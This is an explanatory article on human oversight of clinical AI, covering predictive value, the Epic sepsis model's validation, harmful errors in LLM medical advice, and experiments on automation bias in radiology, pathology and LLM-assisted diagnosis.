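# Human oversight of clinical AI: catching errors, second opinions and limits on use

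## What is human oversight of clinical AI, and what errors is it meant to catch?

Human oversight of clinical AI is any arrangement that lets a person check, change, stop or reverse what an AI system does in patient care. Hospitals and doctors now use such systems to read scans, estimate risks and suggest treatments. The systems make mistakes, some of which can injure a patient before anyone finds them. The three main safeguards are people and procedures that catch errors, human reviews that patients can request in some circumstances, and rules that limit the patients, tasks and settings for which a hospital may use a given system.

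How much these safeguards matter depends on how directly the software affects the decision. Decision support software gives information or advice to a clinician, who then decides. "Clinician in the loop" is a stricter arrangement in which a clinician must review an AI output before it affects a patient. The output of autonomous AI takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first.

### Three kinds of system

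Image readers analyse a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide and mark what looks abnormal, such as a possible lung cancer on a chest X-ray. Risk predictors turn a patient's health record into a score, such as the chance that someone on a hospital ward will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The newest kind of clinical AI is the assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text and generates answers to open-ended requests. A family doctor might paste in a patient's history and ask which tests to order.

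The figures here are American and count different things. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). An authorised device may not be in use. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of hospitals used AI imaging tools in 2022. In a separate survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, about 47% had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*.

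Risk predictors are more common. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Some of those models handle billing and scheduling rather than diagnosis.

LLMs have spread quickly. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI (the family of systems that includes LLMs) in their electronic records, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians used at least one kind of AI tool. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. In the same survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards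 of care, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. A doctor who consults an LLM about a patient is therefore probably using a tool that the FDA has not reviewed as a device.

### One mammogram, from image to treatment

At a breast screening appointment, a radiographer takes X-ray images of both breasts. Software analyses the images, gives them a score and outlines any area that it rates as suspicious. A radiologist then looks at the images and the software's marks, and decides whether to call the woman back. Most women get a letter telling them that all is well. The others return for more images, often an ultrasound scan, and sometimes a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for a pathologist to examine. If the pathologist finds cancer, surgeons and oncologists recommend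 a treatment, and the woman decides whether to accept it. (Programmes differ in the details, such as how many radiologists read each image.)

Clinicians therefore have several chances to correct a false alarm from the software before anyone operates, but far fewer to catch a cancer it misses. If the radiologist also overlooks the cancer, nobody looks again until the woman's next screening or until she finds a lump.

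People can intervene at five points on this path. The first is when the hospital chooses the system, long before the appointment. Hospital staff can test the software on their own past mammograms, set the score at which it raises an alarm, and decide which women it may assess, starting from the manufacturer's stated purpose for the device (its intended use). ASTP found that most hospitals evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Pew Charitable Trusts found little comprehensive piloting or monitoring of imaging AI in 2022.

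Oversight can also take place after the software has run but before anyone sees its output. If the images are blurred, or the woman falls outside the group for which the hospital allows the software, the hospital can withhold the result and have a radiologist read the case alone. Handing a case from the AI to a clinician under a rule fixed in advance is called deferral. The hospital can also require the radiologist to record her own reading before she sees the software's output.

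A clinician then reviews the AI's output. AHRQ, the US government agency for healthcare quality research, calls the clinician "the final filter", but warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss problems the system did not flag.

After the decision, the hospital can compare the software's marks with biopsy results and with cancers found between screenings. The same comparison would also let it notice drift, a change in patients, equipment, practice or software that alters a system's accuracy after testing. Finally, the patient can question the result and ask for a second opinion, a fresh assessment of her case.

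Limits on use apply when the hospital chooses the system and when a rule withholds an output. The patient's claim to human review comes last, but a woman whom both the software and the radiologist have wrongly cleared has little reason to ask for it. The people and procedures that check outputs are left to catch the errors in between, so the number and kind of errors matter a great deal.

### Why most alarms for a rare disease are false

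A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. When an alarm goes off, the clinician needs to know how likely the patient is to have the condition. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct, gives this probability, while sensitivity and specificity do not. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have the condition.

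Suppose a program screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 1% of them have, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Most people would call that a good test.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The program finds 90 of the 100 sick patients. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the healthy ones, and because there are 9,900 of those, 5% comes to 495 people. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of about 15%. The negative predictive value is 99.9%, which sounds excellent until one remembers that 99% of the patients were healthy to begin with. In general:

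$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}$$

Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, matters as much as the quality of the test. If 10% of the patients had the disease instead of 1%, the same program would be right in 900 of 1,350 alarms, or two in three.

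Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The program in the table is right for 9,495 patients, or 95%. A program that never raised an alarm would be right for 99% of patients but would miss everyone with the condition. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the same problem in diagnosing multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The plasma cells that decide the diagnosis may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells on a slide, so a model can score well by classifying the other cells correctly.

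A hospital can choose between more missed cases and more false alarms by setting the score at which the software raises an alarm. If it lowers that score, the software will find more of the sick patients but also send more healthy ones for review. No setting prevents both errors unless every sick patient scores higher than every healthy one.

### Which errors a reviewer can see

Clinical AI can make errors other than false alarms and misses, including some that LLMs make but older systems could not. The table sorts the main types roughly from most to least visible, though the order is a judgement and will vary with the task.

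| Error | What reaches the reviewer | What the reviewer would need to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A mark or alert for a patient who does not have the condition | Time to examine the patient or image, and perhaps a further test |
| Unsafe treatment advice | A recommendation, for example a drug at the wrong dose | Knowledge of the treatment, and the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function |
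| Invented fact | Fluent text with a finding or reference that does not exist | The patient's record or the cited source, open alongside |
| Wrong or stale input | A normal-looking score from bad or missing data | The inputs themselves, with their times, and a warning when one is absent |
| Omission | A sensible plan that lacks a necessary step | A plan or checklist of the reviewer's own, drawn up beforehand |
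| Miss | Nothing, or an "all clear" | A separate reading of cases without alarms, or news of what later happened to the patient |
| Failure in a group or hospital unlike the training data | Outputs that look normal one at a time | Results for many patients, by group and by site |

False alarms come first because they draw attention, although a clinician who has dismissed seven in a row may not look closely at the eighth. Whether a reviewer catches the errors in the next two rows depends on how much checking they do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out that an invented reference or a confident wrong answer reads much like a correct one. It also collects evidence of LLM failures that a reviewer could notice only by asking the question more than once. The models' accuracy changes when the same clinical facts are given in a different order, and repeated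 runs on identical input return inconsistent answers.

To catch the errors in the lower half of the table, the reviewer needs information from outside the output. Failure in particular groups is the extreme case, because the pattern may appear only across many cases. Gitau gives the example of a model that handles typical plasma cells well but fails on the variants most common in aggressive disease. Neither a good average nor any single slide would reveal this failure.

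Oversight is also difficult because reviewers do not always agree on the right answer. Gitau notes that experienced haematologists differ on whether a borderline cell counts as a plasma cell, and that a majority vote among them removes this doubt from the model's training data. If the model then rates such a cell at 52% to 48% and reports only the higher-scoring label, the reviewer cannot tell from the output that the case needed a second look.

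### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a deployed risk predictor involves both missed cases and false alarms. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that scored each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%.

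The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, which gives a positive predictive value of 12%, or about eight patients to evaluate for each real case. Staff were already treating many of those 843. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

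The study summarised the model's performance with the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Michigan's figure was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records, which hospitals fill in differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognise, and when. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that they disagreed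 over how to define the onset and timing of sepsis. Michigan's definition seems more useful for a hospital that wants an early warning.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most alarms were still false (the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%).

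Two of the sites show how prevalence affects the share of alarms that are correct. Specificity was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and only 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet 26% of alarms were correct in Oregon, compared with 20% at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

The new version is also vulnerable to missing inputs, as its scores are unreliable in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that window, so they had no reliable score before sepsis set in. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected or get too many alerts to handle. As of August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals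 on the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study. Whether the new model saves lives is unknown, because the validation was not designed to measure deaths.

### Harmful errors in LLM advice

Researchers can look up afterwards whether a sepsis alert was right. Advice from an LLM is harder to score, because a plan for a patient contains many steps and any of them can be wrong. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), since revised with 2026 models, scores LLM advice on 100 cases across ten specialties. The cases are modelled on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians independently rated every action on a nine-point scale. Leaving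 out a highly rated action counts as an error of omission, and recommending a low-rated one counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three raters said so. Another LLM matched each model's free-text answer to the list, and its matches agreed with physicians' matches about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

Across 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are low in the table above because a reader sees a competent plan and has to think of what is missing. Every model also did worse when the researchers added details that should not have changed the advice.

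These are rates of potential harm if a doctor followed the advice and added nothing. No patients were involved. The grading was strict, and steps that an answer only implied often counted as missing. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might not have treated as part of the question. The cases were mostly low-urgency outpatient problems, so the figures may not apply to hospital wards.

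A smaller, separate body of evidence covers advice to patients. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four earlier general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, gave unsafe responses to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. These percentages are not comparable with the severe-error percentages because they count unsafe replies rather than cases with a severe error.

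### How often clinicians err without AI

These figures are fairly judged only against ordinary care. In a crude version of that comparison, Wu and colleagues found that a plan recommending nothing would carry potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any LLM they tested. They also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The physicians scored higher in both arms that allowed AI, but even then they scored below many of the AI systems working alone. Unaided doctors are therefore not an error-free standard for judging the software on this kind of task.

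Amoei and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 people a year in the United States, or roughly one resident in 400. The estimate excludes wrong diagnoses that did no lasting damage, so diagnostic errors of all kinds must be more common. Because it measures serious harm across the whole population, it isn't directly comparable to the percentages for sepsis alerts or LLM advice, which count errors per patient or per case.

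Clinicians' errors also have different causes from the software's. In a survey of 6,695 physicians cited by Amoei and colleagues, burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. Doctors also tend to give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. A tired radiologist and image-reading software may therefore misread different mammograms, in which case each can catch some of the other's mistakes. But they may also both misread the same difficult ones, and national estimates can't show which is the case. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital check before adopting an LLM, by recording what its clinicians conclude without the model, running the model on the same cases, and scoring both against the same standard.

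## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Clinicians notice some of the AI's errors, but experiments show that they miss many and that wrong advice can lead them to abandon a correct answer they would have reached alone. They also sometimes stick with a wrong answer when the AI has offered the right one. Whether their review makes patients safer depends on how often each of these happens and how often the AI is wrong.

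### How the experiments work

In ordinary practice nobody knows at the time which AI outputs are wrong, so researchers use cases with known answers, such as old scans with a confirmed diagnosis or short written descriptions of a patient (vignettes). They show clinicians AI advice on each case and ensure that some of it is wrong, by planting errors or by choosing cases that a real system got wrong. Then they count how often the clinicians reach the right answer.

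Some experiments compare clinicians' accuracy when the AI's advice is correct with their accuracy when it is wrong. A large gap shows that clinicians' answers tend to follow the AI's, but it doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because part of the gap comes from the help that correct advice gave. Suppose a doctor would be right 70% of the time alone, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The gap is 25 points, but the wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 10. If the wrong advice comes with different cases, those cases may also be harder. Randomly assigning clinicians to correct or wrong advice on the same cases removes this difference in difficulty, but the gap still combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice.

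To measure the harm from wrong AI advice, researchers need to know how clinicians do without any advice. In the most informative experiments, each clinician reads the same cases twice, once alone and once with the AI, several weeks apart so that memory of the cases fades. Researchers can then count reversals, the cases a clinician got right alone but wrong with the AI. A few reversals would happen even without the AI, since people sometimes change their minds when they reread a difficult scan.

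### Wrong advice on mammograms and chest X-rays

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

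When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy rose with experience but stayed below half, at 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced. Diagnostic Imaging reported as a limitation that the radiologists never read the images without AI. The gap of up to 60 points therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones.

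A 2026 experiment did measure how readers performed without the AI, and it used a commercial system's own mistakes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases alone, then again with the AI six weeks later. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, their median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed was 71% without it and 39% with it. They also fixated on those images slightly less often with the AI, at 0.44 times per second against 0.47.

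The result for false alarms was different. For 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with three AI marks on the screen. The software had scored those marks at 10% to 35%, and the low scores may have reassured the readers. This was a pilot with few readers and unusually hard cases, but it fits the expectation that reviewers will catch false alarms more easily than misses.

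Radiologists met this problem long before the current systems. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, summarise the studies of computer-aided detection, earlier software that put marks on mammograms. In an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, the software raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six strongest by 14.5. That is hard to reconcile with Dratsch's finding that experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. It also means that an average over all readers can hide a serious loss among the best.

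Jabbour and colleagues, in a trial published in JAMA in December 2023, tested whether clinicians do better when the AI explains itself. They gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some of the AI models were ordinary. The researchers had deliberately biased others so that they erred systematically. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations, which took the form of image overlays, and 231 saw predictions without them. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the other figures:

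| Clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, several times as much as ordinary advice raised it. The explanations barely helped, and the small difference they made with the biased AI could have been due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients.

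A smaller study had more hopeful results for explanations. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI ratings, then with ratings and heatmaps of the areas that influenced them. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes. Automation bias appeared in 36% of the altered cases without heatmaps and about 17% with them. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps on their third pass through the same images, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

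### Why one pathology study found 7% and another 0.2%

Two studies from 2026 moved the question to pathology, and their headline figures look impossible to reconcile.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then two weeks later with a real AI that was accurate on about half the images and substantially off on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of this threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, giving an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560).

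The experts' estimates got closer to the truth on average with the AI, even though more of these moves across the line were harmful than helpful. The researchers imposed a ten-second countdown on half the images. This left the number of reversals unchanged, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 percentage points to 28. Under time pressure, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost the same weight as their own.

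The other study found far less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their model, PulmoFoundation, by having eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without it, four weeks apart. The AI raised accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. Pathologists were right without the AI but wrong with it, agreeing with its mistake, in only 12 of 5,264 pairs of readings (0.2%).

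Most of the difference comes from how often the AI was wrong. Both percentages use all assisted readings as the denominator, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms (30%) | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | 20% to 46%, by experience |
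| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantially off on about half the images | Correct answers abandoned for the AI's wrong one, out of all assisted readings | 38 of 560 (7%) |
| Guo and colleagues | 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%) | Correct answers abandoned for the AI's wrong one, out of all assisted readings | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |

The lung study looks much less reassuring when only the readings where the AI was wrong are counted. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of those 120 readings (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so at most 39 of the 120 readings involved a pathologist who had been right without it. In 12 of those, or nearly a third, the pathologist ended up with the AI's wrong answer. That share is more useful than the 0.2% to a hospital that wants to know whether its pathologists would catch an AI error, but it is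 uncertain because the 120 readings came from eight pathologists reading only 15 cases.

The tasks also differ. Pathologists often disagree about tumour cell percentages, so an outside number can easily sway them. Some reversals are not caused by bad advice. Guo and colleagues counted 32 readings in which a pathologist was right alone and wrong with the AI, and in 20 of them the pathologist had not adopted an AI mistake.

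### Wrong advice from a language model

An LLM explains its advice in fluent prose, which might make its errors more persuasive than a wrong mark on an image. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians in the trial had first completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

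The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups and gave everyone 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, presented in random order. Both groups could consult conventional resources and recommendations from GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, and were free to ignore the recommendations. The control group received unmodified recommendations, while the other group received recommendations with errors inserted into three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

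The control group scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The control group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. Since only half the vignettes contained errors, the drop on those vignettes was presumably about twice the average, or roughly 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

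Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that this is the ordinary effect of bad information. A doctor who reads a wrong lab result or gets poor advice from a colleague will also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The trial can't refute Zwaan and her co-authors, because both groups had the same AI and the only planned difference was the quality of its advice. To show that doctors defer to machines in particular, the researchers would have needed a third group that received the same errors from a human adviser. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues describe, made a similar comparison. People wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by similar amounts under either label, which supports Zwaan and her co-authors.

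Their objection is weaker as an answer to the safety concern. If the protocol's errors were identifiable, the doctors had evidence in front of them that the advice was wrong and still lost accuracy. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch LLM errors has the same problem even if they would have trusted a colleague just as much. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because warning doctors about AI specifically may do little if they struggle to check any plausible advice. It also fits the mammography results less well. The screening readers spent slightly less effort searching images that the AI had left unmarked, which suggests that the AI changed how they looked as well as what they believed.

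The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether 73.3% is better or worse than these doctors would have done on their own. Nor did it have an untrained group, so the 20-hour course may have reduced the effect without removing it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since run a trial of one possible remedy, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

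### When clinicians discount correct advice

Besides following wrong advice, clinicians can fail to benefit from accurate advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. On average, the AI predictions didn't make the participants more accurate, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

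The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. Their accuracy rose when the AI was highly confident and fell when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a reader who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both readings came from the same X-ray.

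An example shows why that second error matters. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray leads a radiologist to put the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI gives an output that is three times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if they don't. If that output is new evidence, the radiologist should triple the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, the probability should stay at 75%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be too sure of the diagnosis. In the economists' model, giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its value but never makes a reader worse. Double counting can, which explains how accurate advice could lead to no average gain.

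The radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. This is one of the better arguments for keeping a clinician involved, though the algorithm dates from 2019 and developers may find ways to include such information.

The lung pathology trial shows the same reluctance. With the AI's help, the pathologists got about 437 of the 5,264 readings wrong, and the published counts imply that the AI had been right in roughly 340 of those. In more than 300 of these, the pathologist was wrong both alone and after seeing the AI's correct answer. In 477 other readings, the pathologist was wrong alone but right after seeing the AI's correct answer. So when the AI was right and the pathologist alone was wrong, the pathologist reached the right diagnosis only about 60% of the time. In this trial, pathologists failed to use good advice far more often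 than they were misled by bad advice.

A study of real patients found a similar pattern. ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study of 54,991 women, used AI alongside radiologists, who discussed any mammogram that either had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of the women whom a single radiologist had flagged but only 4.6% of those whom the AI alone had flagged. Of the women recalled, 22% in the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the single-radiologist group. Across all flagged women, including those not recalled, the AI-only group still yielded about 10 cancers per 1,000 and the single-radiologist group about 5, so radiologists picking out the most suspicious AI flags would not fully explain the difference. They seem to have required stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags than on their colleagues'. Only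 longer follow-up can show how many cancers they dismissed as a result.

### When does review reduce errors?

A reviewer can correct the AI's mistakes and can also overturn its correct outputs, so review helps only if the corrections outnumber the new errors. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the remaining errors are the AI's mistakes that the reviewer missed plus the mistakes that the reviewer introduced:

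$$\text{error rate after review} = e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than e. Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives

$$e \cdot c > (1-e) \cdot f$$

Take an AI that is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors and overturns 3% of its correct outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong. The reviewer fixes 120 of them and leaves 80. But the reviewer also spoils 3% of the 9,800 correct outputs, which is 294. The total is now 374 errors, so the error rate has gone up from 2% to 3.74%. For review to break even, f would have to be no higher than

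$$f = \frac{e \cdot c}{1-e} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.98} \approx 1.2\%$$

This happens even though the reviewer catches most of the AI's errors and correctly judges 97% of its correct outputs. There are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the reviewer introduces more errors than they remove. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer would reduce the error rate to 6.7%.

The lung pathology trial provides real values for all three quantities. The AI was wrong in 2.3% of readings, and the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 22% of those. They were wrong in nearly 7% of the readings where the AI was right. That rate, f, would have had to be about 0.5% for the pathologists with the AI to match the AI alone. Their final error rate was 8.3%, about half their 16.8% without the AI but more than three times that of the AI alone. Anyone who claims that a combination "works"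 therefore has to say whether they are comparing it with the clinicians alone or the AI alone.

The reader trial does not justify letting PulmoFoundation work alone. The model did much worse on a task outside the trial, predicting from the primary tumour whether lung cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Among consecutive patients, it was wrong in 103 of 386 cases (27%). At that error rate, a reviewer who corrected 60% of the errors would improve overall accuracy even if they also overturned a fifth of the correct predictions.

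The formula also gives all errors equal weight, though they are rarely equally harmful. In the example with 120 corrections and 294 new errors, review would still be worthwhile if the average corrected error would have done more than about two and a half times as much harm as the average new one. That could well be true if the reviewer catches missed cancers but also causes some unnecessary scans. If the reviewer mostly dismisses true alarms, review is even worse than it appears from the count.

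As AI systems improve, they make fewer errors for reviewers to catch, and reviewers have to be more careful about what they overturn. Medical Economics reports the argument that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, putting a physician back in the loop tends to make outcomes worse. Proponents cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The Stanford consultation study is consistent with this argument, as its physicians scored below many AI systems even with AI help. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) makes a similar point about complex medical reasoning, but cautions that such tests do not cover the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

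### How far the evidence applies to hospitals

Almost all of these figures come from vignettes or old images. The participants knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong, which may have made them less careful. They also could not do many of the things that expose an error in practice, such as going back to examine the patient or waiting a day to see whether the treatment works.

The AI was also wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate. In the Pakistani trial, the group with planted errors got wrong advice on three of its six vignettes, and 28 of the 60 mammography cases in the 2026 eye-tracking study involved an AI mistake. Researchers do this because at a realistic error rate they need an enormous number of readings to observe a few failures, as the 15 informative cases in the lung study show. It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. Clinicians who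 keep running into errors may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would in practice, but some of the planted errors may be harder to spot than the ones a real system makes.

The samples are small, with 44 physicians in the LLM trial, ten readers in the eye-tracking study and six in the heatmap study. The technology is often old too. Models newer than GPT-4o probably make fewer errors on similar vignettes, but that would not make doctors better at noticing the errors that remain. Doctors may well get worse at it if errors become rare, because they stop expecting them and because long reliance on AI could erode the skills they need.

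The largest gap in the evidence is patient outcomes. The experiments count false alarms and missed cancers equally as wrong answers, although in a hospital a biopsy would usually correct a false alarm before surgery. Their error rates therefore do not translate directly into numbers of injured patients.

### Should hospitals rely on a clinician in the loop?

The strongest recent case against doing so is *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), written for The BMJ and carried by BMJ Future Health. It opens with an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's output, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she risks liability for a delayed diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right.

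The example shows that a doctor may notice an error and still not correct it, because agreeing with the AI is less work and feels safer. Participants in the experiments above could mostly disagree with the AI without extra work or risk, so clinicians in practice might overturn fewer false alarms than the studies suggest.

Toro-Tobon also argues that the arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. This assumes that clinicians already short of time and attention can detect errors in complex systems whose workings they can't inspect. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues, in a Lancet viewpoint, similarly call this kind of oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

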